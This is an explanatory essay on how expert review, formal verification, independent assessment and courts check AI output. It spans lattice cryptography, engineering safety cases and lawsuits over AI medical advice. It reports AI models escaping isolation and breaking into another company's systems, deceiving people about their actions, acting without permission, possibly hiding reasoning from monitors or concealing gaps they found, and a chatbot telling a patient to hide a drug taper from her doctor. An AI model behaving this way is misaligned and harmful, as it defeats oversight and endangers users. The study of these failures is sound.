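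The two groups certified the statement as well as the proof. The kernel can't certify the statement, because it has no record of what the statement was meant to say. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If somebody typing this into Lean accidentally adds the condition that n is less than 3, the statement covers no cases, because no whole number lies between 2 and 3, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

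The danger is small for the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. Mathematicians have studied the function ζ since the 18th century. An expert can compare the hypothesis with a few lines of Lean and check the handful of definitions behind them.

Yanahama and Sannai (2026) built a tool that finds which parts of a Lean project can affect the meaning of its main theorems and so need human review. It cut the material for review by 94 to 99% in three projects that consisted mostly of proofs, but by only 27% in a project about XMSS, a digital signature scheme, because most of that code was definitions. A mistake in a definition changes what the theorem is about, and applied subjects tend to need many definitions.

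AI systems write everything in *Tau Ceti*, Lean FRO's library of formal mathematics, while people direct and review the roadmaps for what the library should contain.

Lean could confirm that if the two trials reported those results and measured the same underlying effect, the pooled increase in the painkiller estimate is 19%. The doubt is about whether the trials did measure the same effect, which is a question about patients that Lean can't settle. A pharmacist who saw the words "machine-checked" next to the figure might stop asking that question.

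### The lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, reporting results that an internal Claude model found. A lattice is a grid of points in many dimensions, and some lattice problems seem hard even for quantum computers. Two US encryption standards depend on these problems: ML-KEM, which sets up secret keys for encrypted connections, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. One paper describes a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice these standards use. Anthropic also released Lean versions of the main claims, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*.

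Experts have struggled to check such claims by reading. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that would have undermined lattice cryptography, and specialists took eight days to find the error, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* (2024). In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced attacks on HAWK, an experimental signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Claude developed the AES attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was correct, according to Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation*.

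Two weeks before publishing the November papers, Anthropic shared the results with several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers. Most of the proof checking was done in Lean, so these reviewers could concentrate on what the theorem meant for encryption that people use.

The standards are built from blocks. Call the size of each block n and the number of blocks k. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel gives the attack's running time, for a fixed number of blocks, as

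n^(O(log n))

The letter O stands for a constant that the formula leaves unspecified. If that constant is 1, the running time grows far more slowly than an exponential one such as 2ⁿ:

| Block size n | 2ⁿ | n^(log₂ n) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2⁶⁴ |
| 512 | 2⁵¹² | 2⁸¹ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁰⁰ |

The table's figure of 2⁶⁴ for ML-KEM, where n is 256, depends on the constant in the exponent. The theorem is equally true if that constant is 20, which raises the figure to 2¹²⁸⁰, so the table does not show that ML-KEM is nearly broken. The exponent also grows with the number of blocks. The panel estimated how many quantum operations the attack would need at real key sizes and found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would fall far short against the smallest versions of the standards. Those versions are supposed to be about as hard to break as a cipher with 2¹²⁸ keys, so the older attacks, though hopeless, remain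 much better than the new one.

The saving also appears only as n grows, and both standards keep n at 256. They reach higher security levels by adding blocks, which increases the computation the new attack needs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, says the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce the computation those extra blocks add. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will extend to the standards, and a proof of the present theorem couldn't settle that question.

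It was also unclear whether the Lean code states the same claims as the papers. Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist and long-standing sceptic of formal verification, warns in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that formal correctness doesn't make the checked statement equivalent to every published claim. His warning links to a file called "departures" in Anthropic's repository. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, adds that a verified proof may not have the security implications people attribute to it.

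Another of Anthropic's findings can't be checked by machine. The company said it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on the mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured lattices that some other systems use. CIRG treated this as meaningful evidence that unstructured lattices are secure. But a failed search doesn't prove security, and its value as evidence depends on how hard the model looked. The panel therefore urged AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each.

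The panel supplied an independent cost estimate, which was useful because Anthropic was describing its own discovery, though it is fair to ask whether anybody needed the panel. Anthropic had itself said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). A day later, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reached the same view and advised organisations to do nothing for now, since a rushed change of keys was the greater risk. The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and work out its cost, so the expert review was itself partly done by AI. The panel also told organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources.

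The two weeks of private review allowed rumours to spread, including false claims that somebody had broken RSA, an older and very common encryption method, according to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked afterwards why Anthropic had left it to people like Kobeissi to reassure the public about cryptocurrencies. Accurate figures were hard to find even after the release. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ qubits, the units such a machine computes with, but CIRG's figure of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ referred to operations. The attack is impossible in practice under either figure.

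The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), not CIRG, has power over the standards. On 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and it told organisations to move to them faster. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, NIST will also reconsider how long the older algorithms can provide protection and plans to retire them sooner, but it gave no dates.

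NIST's statement gave no reasons for its confidence. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that it named no algorithms and gave no technical detail. A security manager has to read CIRG's footnotes to learn why ML-KEM is still safe, but has to cite NIST for an official decision. This does little harm for now because CIRG and NIST agree.

Nobody outside a small circle can make the same comparison for a second set of discoveries. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them of findings that affect some encryption now in use. The agencies said they saw no immediate or widespread threat, but didn't say which systems were affected. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who know are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. Even if the companies have machine-checked proofs, outsiders have no files to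 run through a checker and no statement to interpret.

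## Safety claims in engineering and AI development

A safety claim is a prediction that some kind of harm won't happen. NIST made one when it expressed confidence in its encryption standards. The fourth passage of the painkiller draft contains another: that the supplier's bulk storage process for the drug is safe.

A good safety record does little to establish that a serious accident is very unlikely. Suppose a supplier has stored a drug for ten years without a fire. If the real chance of a serious fire were 2% a year, a warehouse would still have about an 82% chance of going ten years without one. The supplier would need roughly 30,000 years of operation without a serious fire to show from the record alone that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers therefore have to argue from how a fire could start and what would stop it.

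A safety claim also holds only for a particular use. Lundteigen points out in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university text, that a perfectly reliable device isn't safe if it doesn't suit its purpose. For example, several methods can measure the level of liquid in a tank, but perhaps only one or two will give the true level in a given tank. The assistant's sentence about storage doesn't mention how much of the drug is in the warehouse, or what is next to it.

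### Two errors in a fire analysis

Engineers often set out a safety argument as an event tree, a diagram that starts with an accident and branches at each safeguard that might fail. In Lundteigen's example, a fire breaks out once in ten years on average. Firefighters fail to mobilise half the time, the sprinklers fail 1% of the time, and something blocks the escape routes 30% of the time. If the safeguards fail independently, the yearly frequency of the worst outcome, several deaths and the loss of the building, is

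0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.00015

or about once in 6,700 years. The printed diagram gives 0.000015, which is ten times too low. A reviewer could catch this slip without knowing anything about fires. The frequencies of the four outcomes should add up to the 0.1 fires a year that the tree starts with, and the printed ones add up to about 0.04.

Lundteigen then adds a fire detector, which brings the firefighters sooner. When it works, they fail to put the fire out only 10% of the time. The second tree stops at that point, with no branches for whether the sprinklers work or the exits are clear. Perhaps Lundteigen assumed that an early alarm gets everybody out. But if the sprinklers fail 1% of the time and something blocks the exits 10% of the time, as elsewhere in the same tree, the missing branches add about 0.00001 a year to the frequency of the worst outcome, which is almost exactly the maximum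 the example allows for all causes combined.

Adding up the outcomes wouldn't reveal the missing branches, because the total is the same without them. To find them, a reviewer has to imagine the fire and ask what happens next. The reviewer also has to know the building, because multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a fire can cut the power to the sprinkler pump, the 1% is too low.

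These are teaching examples, but an AI-written analysis can contain the same kinds of error. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will miss the more dangerous kind.

### The engineer in charge

Where US law reserves this sort of safety analysis for licensed engineers, one of them has to seal it. Sealing an analysis that an AI system had already finished would be plan stamping, which engineering boards forbid. The engineer would therefore have to direct the analysis while the assistant was producing it, choosing which accidents to consider, settling the sprinklers' failure rate before the assistant uses it, and deciding where each branch of the event tree ends. The assistant could still look up data, draw the tree and do the calculations. This saves less time than accepting a finished draft, but the engineer can explain why the tree looks as it does.

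One table in Lundteigen's text credits the AI assistant Copilot and lists sample requirements for safety software. One is that the software must shut the process down within 500 milliseconds when the pressure gets too high. This requirement is clear and easy to test, but whether 500 milliseconds is fast enough depends on how quickly pressure rises in the particular plant. An engineer who hasn't worked that out has no basis for approving the number.

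### Independent assessors under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is an international standard for equipment whose safety depends on electronics or software, such as a system that closes a valve when a tank overfills. It grades each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 2 function that rarely has to act must fail less than once in every 100 times it is needed, and each higher level cuts that limit by a factor of ten.

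The standard also requires a functional safety assessment by someone independent of the work. The higher the level, the more separate the assessor must be. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* quotes the minimum levels from the 2010 edition:

| Level | Independent person | Independent department | Independent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Enough | Not required | Not required |
| SIL 2 | May be enough | Preferable | Not required |
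| SIL 3 | Not enough | May be enough | Preferable |
| SIL 4 | Not enough | Not enough | Required |

The rule on assessor independence is meant to protect against people's tendency to confirm their own work, according to Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026). Intertek and Yokogawa both sell assessments, so they have an interest in strict readings of the rule. But Intertek's account of how companies go wrong is believable. Companies discover late in a project that the intended assessor has joined the delivery team or reports to the manager whose work needs assessing.

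Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required* explains that a large firm may use its own staff as an "independent organisation" if their management and resources are separate from those of the main developers. A small firm may have to hire outsiders even to find one independent person.

Under the definition in the ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013), an assessor judges both whether the safety requirements suit the planned use and whether the system meets them. A warehouse might meet a requirement to stay below 25°C and still be dangerous because nobody wrote a requirement about explosive dust.

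Lundteigen describes an assessment by one or two people, who prepare for a few days and then spend a day or two on interviews and spot checks of the main documents. In the process industries, which have their own version of the standard, an assessment is compulsory before a plant starts up and at intervals during its life. Earlier assessments are optional, though design errors cost much less to fix before installation. Spot checks could easily miss an unfinished branch in one event tree, so the assessment can't replace careful work by the designers.

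Engineering uses two reviewers. The engineer who seals a design must have been closely involved in it, while the independent assessor must not have been. AI output is usually reviewed by one person who reads a finished draft. That person lacks the engineer's knowledge of how the work was done and, if they also commissioned the draft, the assessor's independence.

Manufacturers can sometimes rely on a device's operating record instead of some of the usual design rules, but the record has to be extensive. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from Exida, a certification firm, of 30 million operating hours across at least ten different applications. With 1,000 devices running continuously, that takes 3.4 years. A software or hardware upgrade can invalidate the data, and the manufacturer then has to start again.

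AI models could accumulate 30 million hours of use very quickly because many copies run at once. But developers replace the models every few months, and people use them for purposes nobody tested. The hours also count as evidence of safety only if somebody records the failures, and bad answers in private chats often go unrecorded.

### Models that control equipment

Suppose the supplier connects an AI model to the warehouse's cooling and ventilation. If the equipment acts on the model's output without human approval and could injure someone, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch it operate and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or it loses its connection to the model. The limits must be independent of the model, as with a drug pump's dose, so a separate thermostat has to keep the temperature in bounds.

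These rules cover vehicles and robots near people, machinery that can crush or strike, hazardous energy and chemicals, devices that act on the body, safety systems such as alarms and ventilation, and industrial processes. They are better designed than a rule that a person must approve each command, because a person watching a system that nearly always works will stop paying attention. Automatic controls such as thermostats don't have this problem. The policy sets no limit on how many machines one person may watch.

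The safe state depends on the system. A drill is safe when it's off, but a warehouse that has to stay cool may become dangerous if the cooling stops. An independent limit protects only against the danger it is set up to detect. A thermostat wouldn't react if an AI model closed the warehouse's vents to save electricity and let fumes build up.

The requirements don't apply when a qualified person reviews the model's plans, code or commands before the equipment carries them out. If the model writes a weekly ventilation schedule and a technician approves it, Anthropic's policy doesn't require the emergency stop or the independent limit, although the law may. Suppose that ten in 1,000 such schedules are dangerous and the technician catches 60% of them, the same invented rate as for the pharmacist. Four of the 1,000 would then be dangerous schedules that run with no other safeguard required by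 the policy, so a careful supplier would keep the thermostat.

Anthropic also excludes systems that only monitor equipment and report on it, so a model that reads the warehouse's sensors and reports no problems needs no reviewer, even if the manager sends the night watchman home because of that report. A false report of safety can do as much damage as a wrong command, as with the storage passage in the painkiller draft.

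OpenAI has no separate rules for hardware, but its ban on automating high-stakes actions without human review extends to product safety components and critical infrastructure. A year earlier, the ban covered "decisions" in these areas. It now also covers submissions and other steps, so it more clearly applies to an AI agent that files a design change to a pressure relief valve without deciding anything about the plant. But the policy doesn't define a safety component or require an independent limit in case the reviewer makes a mistake.

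### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers also make safety claims about their own models, such as that a model can't escape the computers it trains on. Some now present these claims in safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those already used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI wants a safety case to be required for continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) on a frontier model. It concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

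In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave OpenAI a pressing reason to write guidelines for safer training. The guidelines cover only training, not use by staff or customers, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Their recommendations include stopping models from earning rewards by cheating, tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and storing records of its actions where nobody can alter them. The software that scores a model's work shouldn't see its written reasoning, since a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good could learn to hide what it intends.

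OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends review to a model's later stages, requiring a safety review before the model moves from isolated research systems to practical work by OpenAI's staff, and another before it goes to the public. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. Once the model has wider access, its behaviour and the controls around it matter more. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolation, so that it can find the gaps first.

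OpenAI enforces some safety requirements in software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every OpenAI research job that runs AI agents must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job gets an identification number from a central service called Control Room. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room denies the request and the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job loses access to its model.

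The stop follows the same principle as the warehouse thermostat because it doesn't depend on the code of the job it is stopping. But Control Room can establish only that somebody approved the safety case, so the reviewers have to judge whether its argument is sound.

Those reviewers are mostly insiders. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In its November account, OpenAI still gives the group and the committee these roles, but says only that the group "may" review a decision. An advisory group whose members answer to the people it advises wouldn't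 qualify as an independent organisation under IEC 61508. The committee is further removed, but it oversees decisions and doesn't do its own assessment.

Internal review can still stop a model's release. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The cancellation is good evidence that the tests matter. It was probably a smaller setback for OpenAI than it might have been, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company planned to train later models from the same base.

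The claim that isolation would hold proved wrong in September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet even though OpenAI had tightened its isolation after July. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had AI agents attack the repaired system. The agents found previously unknown flaws. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported further weaknesses in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

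### Outside assessors and audits

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first task is to examine models during training and internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings during training. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.

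Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, far more effort than a typical functional safety assessment. It will test four claims, listed by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

1. training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
2. strong tests don't provoke subversion;
3. models haven't attempted it during internal use;
4. monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

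The third claim can be no more reliable than the fourth. If monitors had an independent 50% chance of noticing each attempt, they would miss all four about 6% of the time. But a model that has found one way to hide its reasoning will probably use it every time, so monitors could miss all four attempts, and even a long clean record would not rule this out.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way.

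Critics consider this access too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to staff. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' copy of an NPR story, also reports OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that the company expects to deepen the arrangement.

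The criticism is fair, because an assessor looking for missing branches in a safety argument needs to talk to people who might know of one, and those people may not want their managers present. Even so, the four assessors are separate organisations, which makes them more independent than any reviewer OpenAI had internally.

OpenAI accepted these assessors voluntarily, under political pressure. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit suits a chemical plant, which changes slowly. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra ready for release within a month of its predecessor, and at that pace a developer could release a dozen models between audits. The auditor would mostly review models after their release, so the audit would be more useful for testing whether the developer's review process works than for checking any one model.

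A better trigger might be a model's capability. On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model. One measure for setting it would be perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity doesn't measure danger directly, but it is useful as a trigger because it is hard to dispute. The same is true of floor area, which Nebraska uses to decide which buildings need an architect or engineer.

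The proposal doesn't say who would decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. NDTV Profit reports in *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* that OpenAI had called in September for international standards on matters including human oversight of automated research, but said these standards wouldn't automatically create compulsory reviews before release. If developers judge their own safeguards under the proposal, they would share a threshold but have no independent assessor.

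### Who can review research that models lead

Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised that work, but supervision can mean anything from choosing each experiment to reading the final summary. A licensed engineer who only read the final summary couldn't put their professional seal on the result.

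OpenAI has warned that people may struggle to monitor or direct AI research as models do more of it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The warning applies especially to safety cases. If a model designs the training, writes the tests and analyses the results, the researchers who sign the safety case may be unable to explain why the tests were appropriate. Outside assessors would be independent, but they would know even less about how the work was done.

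Using a second model as the reviewer would solve the shortage of time but not the problem of independence. Two copies of Claude share their training and probably their blind spots, so having one review the other's safety case is closer to self-review than to review by an outside organisation. A model from another company would be more independent, though it may have learned from much of the same text.

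AI models can be trusted more to attack a system than to judge whether it is safe. When one of OpenAI's agents breaks out of its isolation, an engineer can confirm the gap by repeating the steps, without trusting the agent. When no agent breaks out, the isolation may be good, the agents may not have been skilled enough, or they may have found a gap and not reported it. A safety case needs evidence for the first explanation and against the other two, and people who understand the system still have to judge whether that evidence is good enough.

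## Enforcement by licensing boards, regulators and courts

Courts and regulators can impose far heavier penalties for bad medical advice from AI than a model provider or a journal can, but few of the laws they use require anyone to review the advice. Expert review usually matters indirectly, as evidence for or against a company accused of carelessness.

If a hospital ward gives a patient 350 mg of a painkiller instead of 290 mg and the patient's stomach bleeds, United States law provides five main routes to a penalty. Which one applies depends on who sold the software, who approved the dose and what claims the advertising contained.

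| Route | Who brings the case | What they have to prove | How expert review matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed practice | Licensing board or prosecutor | Someone without a licence practised medicine or claimed to be authorised to | It's a defence if a licensed person really made the decision |
| Consumer deception | Usually a state attorney general | A company's claims were likely to mislead reasonable people about something important | Mainly if the company misled people about the review |
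| Product liability | Injured person or family | A product was defective and the defect caused the injury | A missing release gate may be the defect |
| Professional negligence | Injured person or family | The professional owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent peer and so caused the harm | Careless review is the negligence |
| Medical device law | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A company sold software intended for diagnosis or treatment without the authorisation it needed | Software whose reasoning a professional can check may be exempt |

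### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Character.AI, run by Character Technologies, lets users create chatbot characters for other people to talk to. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine asked a state court to stop the company from practising medicine without a licence. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) calls this the first action in which a state medical board has accused a chatbot of unauthorised practice.

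The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) alleges that an investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose one of the many results, a character called Emilie with the description "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April, according to the petition.

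The investigator reported feeling sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When the investigator asked whether Emilie could assess if medication would help, the character replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and full registration with Britain's General Medical Council. It also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a licence number, PS306189, that isn't valid for practising medicine there.

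Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone but a medical doctor to practise medicine, purport to practise it, or appear authorised to do so, including by using a title such as "physician". The law firm Cooley (2026) thinks this sets a low threshold for a violation, since a company can break the law without delivering any care. The board also doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. If the court finds unlawful practice, it must order the company to stop. The board asked only for that order, not for money.

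The state based its case mostly on the title and the licence number, and didn't allege that Emilie's suggestion of depression was wrong. If the company had removed the title and number and changed nothing else, the board would have had to prove that the conversation itself amounted to practising medicine. AP's *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026) notes that this would raise the question of whether AI can practise medicine or only repeat material from the internet. A ruling about titles would do little to restrain ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which didn't claim to be doctors when reporters tested them.

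Character.AI responds that its characters are fiction. It told Engadget that users create them for entertainment and role-play, and that every chat carries prominent disclaimers (*Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*). The law firm Dechert describes a further argument that someone who has been told a conversation is fictional can't reasonably claim to have relied on it.

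That argument would be stronger in a claim for compensation, because the board can win here without showing that anyone relied on Emilie. The comparison with fiction has some merit, since an actor who plays a doctor on television doesn't need a licence. But a television doctor doesn't ask viewers about their own symptoms or tell them, when asked, that the licence is real. Cooley warns that a disclaimer may even count against a company, as evidence that it knew the law.

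The company may also rely on the federal law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. A user probably wrote Emilie's description, but the company's own model generated the licence number, so the law applies more clearly to the description than to the model's answers.

The case was still pending on 18 August, according to Nath, Quinn and Humphries' *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks* (2026). Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. It hopes to sell the business, and expected a sale by late November or early December, CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports. If nobody makes a suitable offer, it will close the platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

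Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania joined other states in telling the bankruptcy court that any sale must deal with the company's unresolved safety and regulatory problems. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits, but US law makes an exception for governments enforcing their regulatory powers, so the board can probably keep seeking its order. But if the site closes, the case may end before any judge decides whether a chatbot can practise medicine.

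### Florida, Texas and the law on deception

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, mainly over how the company had marketed ChatGPT. The state alleges that OpenAI promoted the chatbot as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and caused other harms. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit, lists the claims as deceptive trade practices, public nuisance and breach of a duty of care to Florida's consumers. According to Mondaq, the state also alleges that the marketing led people to think ChatGPT could diagnose medical conditions.

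A state has to show that the advertising claims were likely to mislead a reasonable person, but it doesn't usually have to find a particular customer who believed them. OpenAI's terms warn against using its services for diagnosis, but such a warning is a weak defence if the advertising gave the opposite impression.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their suits also rely on consumer protection and public nuisance law, and harmful medical advice is only one of the complaints. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages, changes to how ChatGPT works and limits on models that can improve themselves. No court has established any of these allegations.

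Texas has been slower. In August 2025 its attorney general began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio, another service for making chatbots, had misled people by presenting chatbots as mental health tools. Mondaq's account, from June 2026 or later, reports no lawsuit.

Deception law is not well suited to getting AI advice reviewed by experts. OpenAI could comply with much of it by advertising ChatGPT more modestly, and the chatbot could keep giving the same answers without a doctor reviewing them.

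### The suit over a medication taper

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026. On 27 October her parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco, alleging negligence, defective product design and unlicensed practice of medicine, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

The family alleges that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, drew up a daily schedule that cut Wan's dose of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine from 400 mg to zero in about 25 days. No doctor had approved it. Wan was about to lose a job at Amazon and feared the drug was affecting her speech in interviews. The chatbot allegedly told her not to mention the plan at a medical appointment, praised her for declining a blood test that could have revealed it, and described confusion and lost time as signs that the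 brain was adjusting.

The family has the conversation, which the bromide patient's doctors did not. IBTimes UK's *Don't Tell Your Doctor* reports that The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 of Wan's messages with ChatGPT and found that Wan expressed worry about the reduction at least 158 times. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model is no longer available, that newer ones are better at recognising urgent situations, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

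The decision to stop lamotrigine may matter more than the speed of the reduction, and a useful review of that decision needed someone who knew the patient. The drug's US label recommends tapering over at least two weeks for patients who have to stop, so a reviewer who only compared the schedule with the label might have approved it. Wan's neurologist told the Times that, given her medical history, he would never have considered taking her off the drug, and that telling her to stop a treatment that was working would have been malpractice.

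To win on product liability, the family must first persuade the court that ChatGPT's advice is part of a product. In 1991 a US appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom guide wasn't liable under product law to two readers who had trusted it, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The judges said the ideas in a book were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one. A chatbot resembles both a book and software. In 2025 a federal judge let product claims go ahead against Character Technologies over the suicide of a 14-year-old, but the parties settled in January 2026, before trial.

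The family also has to show a defect, and its lawyers point to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, while the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to build a hard limit and should have built one for prescriptions.

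This is evidence that a safer design was possible, but the two limits differ in how hard they are to build and how much harm they could do. A model that refused all questions about prescriptions would also refuse to warn someone that stopping a drug suddenly is dangerous. A narrower limit that only barred the model from writing schedules for stopping a prescribed drug without a doctor would avoid most of that harm.

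Causation may be the hardest part. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which can also happen to people who take their medicine. The family's best evidence is a blood level about a fifth of the lowest usual therapeutic level. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm. When the only evidence is a statistical increase in risk, a common estimate is

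probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

where RR is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. The result passes 50% only when the risk more than doubles.

Suppose that a 350 mg dose of the painkiller carries a 20% higher risk of bleeding than the correct dose of 290 mg. The probability that the extra 60 mg caused any one patient's bleed is then about 17% (0.2/1.2). If 600 patients on the wrong dose bled, about 100 of them would not have bled on the correct dose, but none of the 600 could prove their case from this figure alone. Lawsuits are therefore poor at deterring small errors that affect many people, so review or testing beforehand has to catch them.

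Other families and patients have brought similar claims. Scripps News' *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT gave 19-year-old deadly drug advice* reports that the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose sued in May 2026 over advice ChatGPT allegedly gave about combining drugs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes the pastor's claim that the chatbot's advice delayed treatment until a massive blood clot reached the lungs.

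### The professional who signed

None of those cases involved a reviewer who could be blamed. In the hospital, however, the pharmacist approved the dose, and the patient's lawyer will find the pharmacist's name in the log.

A negligence claim depends on what a competent pharmacist would have done. If the screen showed last year's weight next to this week's, approving 350 mg was probably negligent. If it showed 70 kg with no date, the pharmacist can argue that nobody would have noticed the error, and it would be fairer to sue the hospital or the software company. But jurors hear the case knowing that the patient bled, which makes the error look obvious.

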